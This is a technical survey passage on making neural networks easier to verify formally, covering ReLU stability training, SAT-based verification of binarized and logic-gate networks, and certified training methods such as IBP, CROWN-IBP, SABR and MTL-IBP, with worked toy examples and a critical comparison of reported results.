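Xiao and colleagues tested their loss with a single verifier. In *Training for Verification*, Xu, Mozumder and colleagues (2024) tested it with three newer verifiers and compared it with two methods of their own. Bias shaping finds unstable ReLUs whose input ranges only just cross zero and shifts their biases enough to make them stable. For example, if a ReLU's input ranges from −0.2 to 2.2, adding 0.2 to its bias makes it stable. Stable pruning sets a neuron's weights and bias to zero if its upper bound is barely above zero. Both methods make these changes at intervals during training, so the other weights can adapt.

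All three methods need an estimate of which ReLUs are unstable. Xu and colleagues tried each method with six ways of estimating this, making 18 combinations. Two of the estimates use samples, either the training images themselves or points near them, and can miss instability elsewhere in the region. The other four propagate bounds through the network, and range from plain intervals to optimised linear bounds.

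Xu and colleagues found that verifiers could answer 89% of the queries in the 2022 verification competition within 30 seconds, nearly all of them by coarse bounds or a quick attack. Such queries need little branching, so stability could make little difference. They therefore chose region sizes near the point where a verifier proves about as many queries as it refutes. They trained every network five times and tested each network on 50 such queries, with a limit of 300 seconds per query.

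The stability loss did best when accuracy had to stay the same. It raised the share of stable ReLUs by 26 percentage points in a network with two layers of 256 neurons, and by 55 points in one with six such layers. Verifiers solved up to 5.9 times as many queries, counting those where they found a counterexample. The verifier MN-BaB became 14 times faster on the two-layer network. Some combinations made it more than 30 times faster but lowered accuracy by about one point.

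Gains were modest on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, where most ReLUs were already stable. Stable pruning worked best on that network. On the two-layer network, bias shaping could stabilise more ReLUs than the stability loss, but it lowered accuracy by just over a point.

More precise bounds did not reliably give better networks. Depending on the network and verifier, the stability loss worked best with estimates from the training images, plain intervals or symbolic intervals. The most elaborate bounds made training more than five times slower, and were impractical with the stability loss on the convolutional network. This supports Xiao and colleagues' choice of bounds that are quick to compute, at least for the small regions in this study.

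### Consistency without bounds

Liu and colleagues avoid bounds altogether. They argue that a network trained for stability on one region size may lose it on another, because the bounds shift. Their method, neuron behaviour consistency, compares the network's internal values on a training image x with those on a nearby image x′. Ideally, each ReLU would be in the same state for both. That is another sign test with no useful gradient, so they use a smooth substitute,

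C(x, x′) = Σᵢ cos(ẑᵢ(x), ẑᵢ(x′)) / γᵢ − KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

Here ẑᵢ is the vector of inputs to the ReLUs of layer i, and the cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The divisor γᵢ is larger for layers with more neurons, which leaves those layers freer to learn complex features. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two outputs are. Training first searches for the x′ with the lowest consistency, taking ten small steps from a random start. It then adjusts the weights to raise the consistency at that x′ while still classifying x correctly.

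The substitute can miss ReLUs that change state, for two reasons. Large values dominate cosine similarity, so a small value can change sign and barely affect it. For example, the vectors (3, 0.1) and (3, −0.1) have a similarity of 0.998, although the second ReLU has switched off. The search for x′ may also miss the point where a ReLU changes state. This method may therefore penalise too few ReLUs, unlike the stability loss, which penalises too many.

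Liu and colleagues trained networks with 0.16 to 2.4 million parameters and verified them with α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound tool that has performed best in the yearly competitions. The table shows the share of test images proved robust in four cases, including networks trained with both methods.

| Data and network | Allowed change | Stability loss | Consistency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 0.3 | 7.0% | 60.1% | 79.4% |
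| MNIST, large | 0.2 | 1.5% | 46.3% | 88.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, medium | 0.3 | 30.0% | 17.4% | 35.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, large | 0.3 | 0.0% | 17.4% | 30.6% |

Consistency has a large lead on MNIST, but the comparison probably overstates its advantage because the baseline, the stability loss, looks weak. Liu and colleagues report 7.0% for the stability loss, and only 2.4% of that network's ReLUs were stable. Xiao and colleagues had proved 80.7% of MNIST images robust at 0.3, with an older verifier, the same time limit and a network of similar size and layout. Liu and colleagues say they used the original settings, but Xiao and colleagues combined the loss with L1 regularisation and two kinds of pruning, so a missing step might explain the gap.

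On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the stability loss did better in five of six tests on the small and medium networks, though some margins were only about a point. It did much worse on the large network, though its test accuracy there was higher. The share of stable ReLUs is an unreliable guide to how many images the verifier can prove. On the medium network at 0.3, consistency kept 57% of the ReLUs stable and the stability loss only 13%, yet the verifier proved far more images for the network trained with the stability loss.

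Differences in accuracy make such comparisons hard to interpret, so Liu and colleagues also tuned the methods to similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 2/255. For the smallest network, at about 69% accuracy, the methods were practically equal, with robustness proved for 92 of 200 images using consistency and 89 using the stability loss. At 75% accuracy, the counts were 66 for consistency and 3 for the stability loss. Much of that gap arose because the consistency network was more robust, classifying 56% of images correctly under attack, compared with 26% for the other network. For the largest network, at 77% to 78% accuracy, the counts were 51 for consistency and 5 for the stability loss.

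Combining the methods gave the best results in all four cases in the table, but test accuracy was 0.5 to 7.5 points lower than with the stability loss alone. On the small Fashion-MNIST network, however, the verifier proved fewer images with the combination than with the stability loss alone.

### Finding stable ReLUs during the search

All these methods change the network, which is a problem if it is already in use or has passed other tests. Xu (2024), in *Understanding and Enhancing Neural Network Verification Performance*, takes a second approach to the same bottleneck, letting the verifier stabilise ReLUs as it runs. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, built a verifier called VeriStable on this idea.

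A split can leave other ReLUs with only one possible state, as in the toy network with z − 0.5 and 0.5 − z, but ordinary bounds can be too loose to show it. VeriStable therefore does extra work at selected points in the search:

1. It builds a mixed-integer program that includes all the ReLU states fixed so far.
2. It ranks the undecided ReLUs by how close one of their bounds is to zero, and picks the top 64.
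3. For each of these, it asks a solver to tighten the bound nearer to zero, and then the other one if the ReLU is still unstable.
4. If a bound reaches zero, VeriStable fixes the ReLU's state and never has to branch on it in that part of the search.

In an example with four hidden neurons, one ReLU's input initially ranges from −0.16 to 0.9. The solver raises the lower bound to 0, so the ReLU is active throughout and VeriStable doesn't need to split on it. If the solver fails to tighten a bound, the search continues with the old one.

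Duong and colleagues tested stabilisation on 51 hard MNIST queries with a 900-second limit. NeuralSAT, the verifier they built on, solved 4. Adding only stabilisation raised this to 6, and adding only parallel search over many branches raised it to 14. With both, the tool solved 38, and with restarts as well it solved 48. Stabilisation helped much more when combined with parallel search because it narrows the search tree, so the parallel search can cover more of it. Stabilisation worked best early in the search, when each fixed ReLU removes the most branches.

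On the same queries, α,β-CROWN solved 40 and MN-BaB solved 20. These two tools were at a disadvantage because Duong and colleagues had removed every query that either could solve within 200 seconds. On a wider set of 580 queries, VeriStable solved 576 and α,β-CROWN solved 565.

### What training adds to a better verifier

Stability training can still help as verifiers improve. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) tightens bounds inside the verifier, which reduces the same exponential worst case that stability training does, so the two reductions can multiply.

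Tighter bounds and training partly remove the same unstable ReLUs. Tighter bounds can settle ReLUs that only appear unstable, without retraining, but only training can stabilise those that really change state within the region. Training's lasting contribution to speed should therefore come from these truly unstable ReLUs, unless verifiers become able to handle them with less computation. *SART* (2026) argues that a mixed-integer encoding does not need a separate binary variable for every unstable ReLU. If this holds up in practice, reducing the number of unstable ReLUs will save less time.

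In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of stability training depended on the verifier. MN-BaB solved all 50 queries on both fully connected networks without it, so training could only save time there. The other two verifiers solved many more queries with it. Stronger verifiers remove the need for stability training on some queries, but it remains useful on larger networks and wider regions.

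The gains in provable accuracy are less certain than the gains in speed. In all five of Xiao and colleagues' settings, the upper limit on robustness is lower with the stability loss than without it. On MNIST at 0.1, the difference hardly matters, because a perfect verifier could prove at most about 0.1 points more for the control than they proved for the stable network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the stable network's provable accuracy cannot exceed 22.7%, while the control's might reach 31.3%. The stability loss nearly tripled provable accuracy in that setting with the verifier of 2018, but a fast enough verifier might show that the control is more robust.

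## Binary and other discrete networks checked by logic solvers

Sparse or stable networks still have real-valued weights, so a verifier has to bound ranges of values and solve linear programs. A binarized neural network (BNN) restricts its weights and the outputs of its hidden neurons to two values, though weights may also be zero, which removes the connection. Each hidden neuron is either on or off, so the whole network is equivalent to a formula over true/false variables. Verifying it is a case of Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the general form of 3SAT. Modern SAT solvers handle industrial-scale formulas even though SAT is hard in the worst case.

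### From a neuron to a logical constraint

A binary neuron adds up its inputs with weights of −1, 0 or 1. Batch normalisation then multiplies the sum by one constant and adds another, both fixed after training, and the neuron outputs 1 if the result is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Take a neuron with three inputs, weights 1, −1 and 1, and a normalisation step that multiplies by 0.4 and subtracts 0.2:

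y = 1 exactly when 0.4(x₁ − x₂ + x₃) − 0.2 ≥ 0

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, turn such a condition into logic as follows:

1. Divide by the multiplier, which gives x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 0.5. (A negative multiplier would reverse the inequality.)
2. Replace −x₂ with (not x₂) − 1, which has the same value whether x₂ is 0 or 1. The condition becomes x₁ + (not x₂) + x₃ ≥ 1.5.
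3. Round 1.5 up to 2. This changes nothing, because the left side is always a whole number.

So y is true if and only if at least two of the literals x₁, not x₂ and x₃ are true, where a literal is a variable or its negation. Constraints of this form are called reified cardinality constraints.

Standard SAT solvers accept only clauses, which are lists of literals of which at least one must be true. The example needs six clauses: three to make y true whenever two of the literals are true, and three to make it false whenever two are false. For a neuron that needs at least 50 of 100 literals, the same approach would take about 10²⁹ clauses in each direction. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this with a running count. They add a variable r(i, j) that is true when at least j of the first i literals are true:

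r(i, j) ⇔ r(i−1, j) or (lᵢ and r(i−1, j−1))

This takes about n × b extra variables for n literals and a bound of b, or 5,000 for the neuron with 100 inputs.

A robustness query combines three conditions: the input lies in the allowed region, every neuron's constraint holds, and some wrong class scores higher than the correct one. Comparing two scores also reduces to counting literals. An assignment that satisfies all three conditions is an adversarial example, and if none exists, the network is robust around the image.

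### How the solver finds a counterexample

Suppose a second neuron, z, is true if and only if at least one of the literals not x₁ and not x₃ is true, and the specification is that y and z are never both true. The solver looks for an input that makes both true:

1. It tries setting x₂ to true. The literal not x₂ is now false, so x₁ and x₃ must both be true for y to be true.
2. Both of z's literals are then false, which contradicts z being true. The solver traces the conflict back to x₂ and adds the clause "not x₂", which rules out half of all inputs for the rest of the search.
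3. With x₂ false, it tries setting x₁ to true. Now z requires x₃ to be false, and y already has its two true literals.

The input (1, 0, 0) is therefore a counterexample. If every choice had led to a conflict, the added clauses would eventually have contradicted each other, proving that the specification holds.

Narodytska and colleagues used a SAT solver to check networks with five fully connected layers, one of which reached 95.7% test accuracy on MNIST. The formulas averaged about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. When each pixel could change by at most one grey level, the SAT solver settled 180 of 200 MNIST queries with a 300-second limit, compared with 130 for an integer-programming solver.

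They also tried splitting the formula after the first layer. The solver looks for a pattern of first-layer outputs that some allowed input produces, and checks whether the remaining layers can misclassify it. If they can't, it excludes that pattern and all others that fail for the same reason. This cut the average time for solved MNIST queries from 77 to 34 seconds, but the solver settled slightly fewer queries, 171.

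The proofs covered only very small changes. For digits on photographic backgrounds, the split search proved 138 of 200 images robust to changes of one grey level, 21 to changes of three levels and 4 to changes of five. Five levels are about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a fifth of the smallest change in Xiao and colleagues' MNIST experiments. Jia and Rinard write that verifiers for binary networks had until then scaled even worse than those for real-valued networks.

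### Changing the solver and the training together

Jia and Rinard modified the solver MiniSat to handle cardinality constraints directly. Their version, MiniSatCS, stores "y is true if and only if at most b of these literals are true" as a single constraint and counts the literals that have been assigned values. Once more than b are true, y must be false. If y is true and b literals are true, all the others must be false. On one large MNIST network, this reduced the mean solve time from 226 seconds to 0.66. Across all their tests, MiniSatCS was between 1.35 and about 5,100 times faster than the other solvers on the same networks.

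The other changes concern training. Earlier work made binary networks sparse by setting every weight below a threshold to zero, but this spread the zeros unevenly across layers. In a small MNIST network, 84% of the weights in the largest fully connected layer were zero, compared with 16% in the first convolutional layer. The convolutional layer applies the same weights at 196 positions in the image, so each of its non-zero weights appears in 196 constraints.

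Jia and Rinard's remedy, BinMask, gives each weight w a second trainable number m. The network uses the sign of w if m is at least zero, and a weight of zero otherwise, so whether a connection is kept does not depend on its sign. A penalty pulls positive values of m towards zero. In the small MNIST network, BinMask produced between 83% and 92% zeros in every layer. The overall share of zeros rose only from 81% to 84%, and test accuracy fell from 97.6% to 97.4%, but the mean solve time dropped from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds.

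The mean exaggerates the gain because 6 of the 40 test queries on the first network reached the one-hour limit, and these timeouts account for 540 seconds of its 756-second mean. The median fell from 4.3 seconds to 0.002, a factor of about 2,000. The BinMask network was also more robust. The solver proved robustness for about half of the images on the BinMask network and for none on the other, although neither network was trained adversarially.

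For larger networks BinMask was not enough. With it alone, 65% of queries on an adversarially trained MNIST network still timed out after an hour. Jia and Rinard therefore added a penalty on high cardinality bounds,

η · max(b − 5, 0)

where η sets the strength. If b is 150, the solver may have to fix 151 literals as true before it can conclude that y is false. If b is 2, three are enough.

| Data and allowed change | Mean bound | Mean solve time | Test accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
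|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 148.3 → 2.7 | 2,443 → 0.005 s | 98.9 → 96.3% | 89.2 → 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 123.8 → 2.1 | 206 → 0.009 s | 53.9 → 35.2% | 15.3 → 24.7% |

The table gives values without the penalty, then with it at full strength. Jia and Rinard suggest that the penalty acts as a regulariser that favours robustness over ordinary accuracy. The CIFAR-10 results fit that explanation, but the loss of almost 19 points in test accuracy is large. With a penalty one fiftieth as strong, verification on CIFAR-10 was nearly as fast, at 0.010 seconds, and test accuracy was 40.8%. The verifier proved that network robust on 19.3% of the images, compared with 20.1% for the network trained with the full penalty.

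The fourth change, adaptive gradient cancelling, improves robustness more than speed. Like the sign test behind the stability loss, the step from a sum r to an on/off output has no useful gradient, so training needs a substitute slope, usually 1 when r lies between −1 and 1, and 0 elsewhere. This substitute gives misleading gradients to both the training and the attack used in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a large network trained with this substitute classified 22.8% of images correctly under attack, but the exact verifier showed that only 11.1% were robust.

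Jia and Rinard use the slope 1 − tanh²(αr) instead, and at the start of each pass through the training data they choose the α that makes the attack most successful. This raised provable accuracy to 20.1%. Adding adversarial examples found by the verifier in the last ten passes raised it to 22.6%.

### How binary and real-valued networks compare

Jia and Rinard compared their binary networks with Xiao and colleagues' real-valued networks of the same architectures, which were trained for ReLU stability. Each cell in the table gives the result for the real-valued network first, then the binary one. Times are averages per image and include the time to build the formula or program.

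| Data, allowed change, network | Test accuracy | Provable accuracy | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1, small | 98.7 → 97.4% | 94.3 → 89.3% | 5.5 → 0.016 s | 338 |
| MNIST, 0.1, large | 99.0 → 97.5% | 95.6 → 91.7% | 157 → 0.11 s | 1,408 |
| MNIST, 0.3, small | 97.3 → 94.3% | 80.7 → 66.4% | 7.1 → 0.015 s | 488 |
| MNIST, 0.3, large | 97.5 → 96.4% | 59.6 → 77.6% | 204 → 0.12 s | 1,729 |
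| CIFAR-10, 2/255, small | 61.1 → 46.6% | 45.9 → 26.1% | 66 → 0.027 s | 2,441 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, large | 61.4 → 47.4% | 41.4 → 30.5% | 366 → 0.18 s | 2,091 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, small | 40.5 → 37.8% | 20.3 → 18.9% | 61 → 0.033 s | 1,855 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, large | 42.8 → 35.0% | 19.8 → 22.6% | 422 → 0.18 s | 2,369 |

The binary network has lower provable accuracy than the real-valued network in six of the eight rows, by 14 points on the small MNIST network at 0.3 and by 20 on the small CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, so Jia and Rinard are generous in describing the two as comparable in most cases. In the two rows where the binary network leads, the real-valued verifier ran out of time on 24% and 5% of the images. If the real-valued networks were robust on all of those images, they would lead there too.

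The small binary network trained for changes of 8/255 also had higher provable accuracy at 2/255 than the one trained for 2/255 (32.2% compared with 26.1%).

The speed-ups don't come from a controlled comparison either. Jia and Rinard took the real-valued times from Xiao and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning the experiments, so the hardware differs. Later real-valued verifiers are also faster. But hardware is unlikely to explain a factor of several hundred. One clear reason for the gap is that translating a binary network into logic takes a single pass over its weights, while the real-valued verifier has to compute new bounds for every image.

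Rounding the input also makes the binary queries smaller. Jia and Rinard round each pixel to a multiple of a fixed step, 0.61 for MNIST and 0.064 for CIFAR-10. The step is slightly more than twice the largest pixel change they allow, so a change can move a pixel to at most one other level, and each pixel adds at most one true/false variable. Most of an MNIST image is black background, and a completely black pixel changed by 0.3 still rounds to black and adds no variable. The proofs are valid because the rounding is part of the network, but some of the speed and robustness comes from discarding detail in the input.

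Encoding networks as logic also makes unusual queries easy to state. Jia and Rinard combined two MNIST networks and rejected any input on which the networks disagreed, so an attack had to make both give the same wrong answer. At a perturbation bound of 0.3, attacks succeeded on 17.2% of images, compared with 22.4% for the better network alone, and solving took 0.003 seconds per image.

### Proofs about the program that runs

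A proof for a real-valued network usually assumes exact arithmetic, but the deployed program uses floating-point numbers and rounds after every operation, so (a + b) + c can give a different result from a + (b + c). In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note that such differences are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that verifiers produce. Jia and Rinard had already used these differences to construct adversarial examples for networks that an exact verifier had certified as robust.

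A binary network largely avoids this problem. Its hidden layers only count literals and compare the counts with whole numbers, which computers do exactly. The proof then applies to the running program if the program uses the same whole-number thresholds as the formula and rounds the pixels exactly as the formula assumes. If the program computed batch normalisation in floating point instead, a sum very close to a threshold could fall on the wrong side.

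For floating-point networks, the direct alternative is to verify the program code itself. Manino and colleagues give an example of an error that such a check must catch. The SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

Eight general-purpose software verifiers gave, on average, a correct verdict for 11% of 912 small C programs with known answers and an incorrect one for 3%. The programs ranged from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and the verifiers could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Supplying code for mathematical functions that the verifiers did not support made little difference. The verifiers have improved over the years. Wrong verdicts are especially damaging here, because the only reason to verify the code is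 to obtain a more trustworthy proof.

### Truth tables and logic gates

*Truth Table Net* (Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues, 2024) gets an exact logical formula from a network with real-valued weights by letting each filter read at most 16 binary inputs and give a binary output. After training, a program runs each filter on all possible inputs, at most 65,536, and records the outputs in a truth table. This takes less than a millisecond per filter on an ordinary computer. In one four-input example, the filter outputs 1 only for the input (0, 0, 0, 1), so it is equivalent to "not x₀, not x₁, not x₂, and x₃". A standard algorithm converts each table into clauses and finds the smallest possible formula for filters with up to 12 inputs.

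Benamira and colleagues report that verifying robustness takes about 10 milliseconds, compared with about 100 seconds for leading real-valued verifiers. As with Jia and Rinard's figures, the two times are for different networks. The architecture also reached 41% accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, but the verification times are for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Logic-gate networks have no weights after training. In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) build them from gates such as AND and XOR. During training, each gate is a weighted mixture of all 16 possible functions of two binary inputs, so gradients can adjust the proportions. Afterwards, each gate keeps a single function. The connections between gates are random and never change. The trained networks can classify more than a million MNIST images per second on a single processor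 core.

Since each gate translates directly into a few clauses, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, could ask a harder question than robustness around one image. They wanted a guarantee for every pair of similar inputs x and x′:

if confidence(x) > κ, then f(x) = f(x′)

Each class has its own block of output gates, and confidence is the winning class's share of the output gates that are on. For fairness, "similar" means x and x′ differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender or ethnicity. The formula contains two copies of the network, one for each input, and the SAT solver looks for a pair that breaks the rule. Repeating the query with different values of κ gives the lowest confidence above which the guarantee holds.

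Kresse and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on five tabular data sets about people, covering income, credit, law school and criminal justice. For fairness with respect to ethnicity, the solver finished within eight hours for every network except those with more than 100 gates per layer trained on the German credit data. That data set has only 1,000 records but has 16 features, the most of the five. For fairness with respect to gender, the solver finished for only one of the German credit networks with 150 gates per layer and for none of the larger ones.

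Much of the difficulty of verification seems to come from counting the output gates. On the income data, enlarging the output layer increased verification time substantially, while enlarging earlier layers made little difference. But adding gates to the output layer gave 83.4% accuracy, compared with 82.6% when they were added to earlier layers.

When Kresse and colleagues allowed larger differences between x and x′ on the two-class income data, the solver could prove the robustness rule only for confidence levels that no input reaches, so those guarantees covered no inputs. They checked for this by asking the solver for an input with the required confidence, because the proofs would otherwise have looked successful.

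They could not compare their results directly with those for real-valued networks. Earlier work on fairness used networks of similar accuracy on two of the same data sets. It found counterexamples or ran out of time, and did not prove any network fair. However, the property it checked was stricter because it did not take confidence into account.

Accuracy on images is still limited. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* reports 72.09% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a fully Boolean network from 2026. It excludes larger logic-gate models from the comparison because they first process the image with floating-point layers. A proof about those models would also have to account for rounding errors in these layers.

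### Discrete does not mean easy

A binary network can be as hard to verify as a ReLU network in the worst case, and the translation from 3SAT is simpler. Each clause becomes a neuron that is true when none of the clause's three literals is true. The output neuron is true when none of these clause neurons is. The output can be true exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause, so verifying binary networks is NP-hard too.

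Each clause neuron in this network has only three non-zero weights, and every constraint has the form "at most zero of these literals are true", so its bound is as low as possible. Sparsity from BinMask and a penalty on high bounds made Jia and Rinard's trained networks much faster to verify, but neither sparsity nor low bounds guarantees fast verification.

Compiling a binary neural network into a suitable logical form can make it efficient to verify and explain, but the compilation itself is hard. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) shows how to compile each neuron into a circuit on which certain questions are quick to answer. When these circuits are connected into a network, the combined circuit may lose that property. Another round of compilation can restore it, which makes verification and explanation queries efficient.

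Networks whose numbers can take more than two values are harder for these methods to verify. Quantised networks typically store numbers as integers of a few bits, often eight, to save memory and energy. Narodytska and colleagues note that their encoding could in principle handle such networks, but scaling would be even more difficult. A bit-exact proof has to represent each multiplication, addition and rounding step on those integers, whereas for a binary neuron it only has to represent a count.

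Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, asked whether verifying quantised networks was slow only because the tools were immature. They showed that verification is NP-hard, by the same kind of translation from 3SAT. It becomes PSPACE-hard when the condition on the outputs is a bit-vector formula, which describes numbers through operations on their individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time, and most computer scientists believe it is larger than NP.

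This stronger result does not apply to an ordinary robustness query on 8-bit numbers. That query is in NP, because running the network on a proposed adversarial example is enough to check it.

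## Training against the verifier's own bounds

Certified training aims to make branching unnecessary, whereas stability training reduces the computation a complete verifier needs for it. The goal is for one pass of incomplete bounds, which take little computation, to be enough to prove robustness. ReLUs may stay unstable as long as the bounds on the final scores guarantee that the correct class scores highest. Certified training computes these bounds at every training step and includes them in the loss.

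### The loss and a worked example

For an image x with label t, interval bound propagation gives a lower and an upper bound on each class score over the allowed region. The worst-case scores ẑ combine the lower bound for class t with the upper bounds for all other classes. The training loss mixes the ordinary loss with the loss on these scores:

L = (1 − κ) · ℓ(f(x), t) + κ · ℓ(ẑ, t)

Here ℓ is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. With two classes it equals ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the correct score minus the wrong one. Cross-entropy decreases as the correct score rises and increases as the wrong scores rise, so ℓ(ẑ, t) is at least as large as the loss on any input in the region. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that this simple method could compete with much more elaborate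 ones. Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, use the same mixture and raise κ linearly from 0 to 0.5 during training.

The first toy network from the opening section shows how the loss behaves. Its input z lies between 0 and 1, and its hidden neurons compute z + 2 and 2 − z. Suppose class A's score is the sum of the two neurons, class B's score is the first neuron alone, and A is the correct class.

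- At the centre of the region, z = 0.5, the scores are 4 and 2.5. The margin is 1.5 and the ordinary loss is 0.201.
- Interval arithmetic puts A's score between 3 and 5 and B's between 2 and 3. The worst-case scores are 3 and 3, so the margin is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693.
- With κ = 0.5, the mixed loss is 0.447.

The network is in fact robust. A's score is always 4 because z cancels, and B's never exceeds 3, so the true worst-case loss is 0.313. The training step computes a loss of 0.693 and changes the weights to reduce it, even though part of that loss comes from the bounds and not the network.

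Implementations usually avoid some of this error by bounding the difference between the scores directly. In the example, the difference simplifies to 2 − z, which is at least 1, so the bound becomes exact. This only handles cancellations in the last layer, not those in earlier layers.

### Why the region grows gradually

Interval bounds are loosest in an untrained network. Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs of size 1, with weights of 0.1 and random signs. The terms of its weighted sum mostly cancel, leaving about 0.1 × √100 = 1. If each input can also vary by some radius r, the radii add up without cancelling, to 0.1 × 100 × r, or 10r. The interval therefore grows roughly tenfold with each layer, while the signal stays the same size. ReLUs slow this growth but do not stop it. After a few layers, the bounds are too wide for the loss to guide classification.

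Training therefore starts with an allowed change of zero, where the interval loss equals the ordinary loss, and widens the region over many passes through the data. In the toy example, halving the region to z between 0.25 and 0.75 raises the worst-case margin from 0 to 0.75 and lowers the interval loss from 0.693 to 0.387. The network can learn the classes first and tighten its intervals as the region grows. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, shortened the widening phase by choosing initial weights that keep the intervals from exploding and by adding penalties that limit the intervals early in training.

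### What the variants change

Later methods keep the basic approach but replace the interval term. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and tighter linear bounds for the output. To compute the linear bounds, it encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines, then works backwards from the scores, substituting one layer into the next until each bound is a linear function of the input. Substitution preserves cancellations, so in the toy example it gives A's score as exactly 4. During training, the method shifts weight from these bounds to plain intervals, so the tighter bounds help mainly at the start, when intervals are least informative.

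Small-box training, or SABR, from *Certified Training: Small Boxes Are All You Need* by Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), keeps the intervals but applies them to only part of the region:

1. Choose a small box, with a radius that is a fixed fraction of the full one.
2. Run an attack to find an input with a high loss.
3. Place the small box around that input, shifting it if necessary so that it stays inside the full region.
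4. Propagate intervals from the small box and use the resulting worst-case scores.

In the toy example, B's score is highest at z = 1, so a small box with a fifth of the full radius runs from z = 0.8 to z = 1. The interval margin over this box is 0.8.

MTL-IBP is simpler still. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2024), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, take a weighted average of the loss at an adversarial example and the interval loss over the full region:

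L = (1 − α) · ℓ(f(x′), t) + α · ℓ(ẑ, t)

where x′ comes from an attack. Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training and setting it to 1 gives pure interval training. The table applies each loss to the toy example.

| Loss | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | the score at z = 0.5 | 0.201 |
| Adversarial | the worst input, z = 1 | 0.313 |
| IBP | intervals over the full region | 0.693 |
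| CROWN-IBP (linear bounds) | linear bounds over the full region | 0.313 |
| SABR | intervals from z = 0.8 to z = 1 | 0.371 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.1 | nine parts adversarial, one part IBP | 0.351 |

The values for SABR and MTL-IBP are close to the true worst case of 0.313, but neither loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on it. If the attack misses the worst input, SABR's small box may miss it too. MTL-IBP averages a value that is too low with one that is too high, so the result can fall on either side of the true worst case. These methods give up the guarantee during training to constrain the weights less, and rely on a stronger verifier afterwards. De Palma and colleagues think the most important property is that a single parameter can tune the loss between the two extremes. They also found that approximating the worst-case loss more closely does not necessarily produce a better balance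 between accuracy and robustness.

Set-based training was developed at the Technical University of Munich by the group behind the verifier CORA. In *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) propagate zonotopes instead of intervals. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. The toy input becomes z = 0.5 + 0.5β, with β between −1 and 1, so the hidden neurons are 2.5 + 0.5β and 1.5 − 0.5β. The β terms cancel when the neurons are added, so their sum is exactly 4. The training objective combines the error at the centre of the output set with a penalty on the set's size. Training computes a gradient for every possible output, directed so that the set shrinks towards its centre. In the toy example, this penalty would apply only to B's score, while a penalty on interval widths would also apply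 to A's score, which never changes.

Researchers were still using MTL-IBP for leading results in 2026. Ladner and colleagues include a competition benchmark of six MTL-IBP networks, which Konstantin Kaulen trained with the CTRAIN library and describes as state of the art. It is less certain how much of the progress since 2018 is due to the losses. When Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the older and newer methods with the same schedules, tuning and verifier in *CTBench*, the newer methods' advantage shrank considerably.

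Deshmukh and colleagues dispute that certified training is worthwhile on colour photographs. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.006, they report proofs for 1% of images with interval training and 67% with adversarial training. But they trained the interval network for changes of 2/255 and the adversarial one for 8/255. Their MNIST figures also look wrong. For a single interval-trained network, the share of images proved rises from 18% for changes of up to 0.01 to 78% for changes of up to 0.08, although any proof for the larger changes also covers the smaller ones. An error that large makes the CIFAR-10 comparison hard to trust.

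### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Networks trained with plain intervals often end up with higher provable accuracy than networks trained with tighter relaxations, even when the same precise verifier checks both. This is surprising, because one would expect a more precise bound to give a better training signal.

If a relaxation is at least as tight as interval bounds on every network, its loss is never higher than the interval loss for the same weights, so its lowest achievable loss is no higher either. A good solution therefore exists, at least for the training images, and the difficulty of training with tighter bounds must lie in finding that solution by gradient descent.

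In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) identify two properties that make tight relaxations hard to optimise. The first is discontinuity. CROWN, the method behind the linear bounds above, bounds each unstable ReLU from below with a line, commonly either zero or the input itself, whichever leaves the smaller gap. If a ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 0.99, the line is zero and the lower bound on the output is 0. If the upper end moves to 1.01, the line becomes the input itself and the lower bound drops to −1. A tiny change in a weight can therefore make the loss jump, and the gradient does not reflect that jump. Interval bounds, by contrast, change continuously with the weights.

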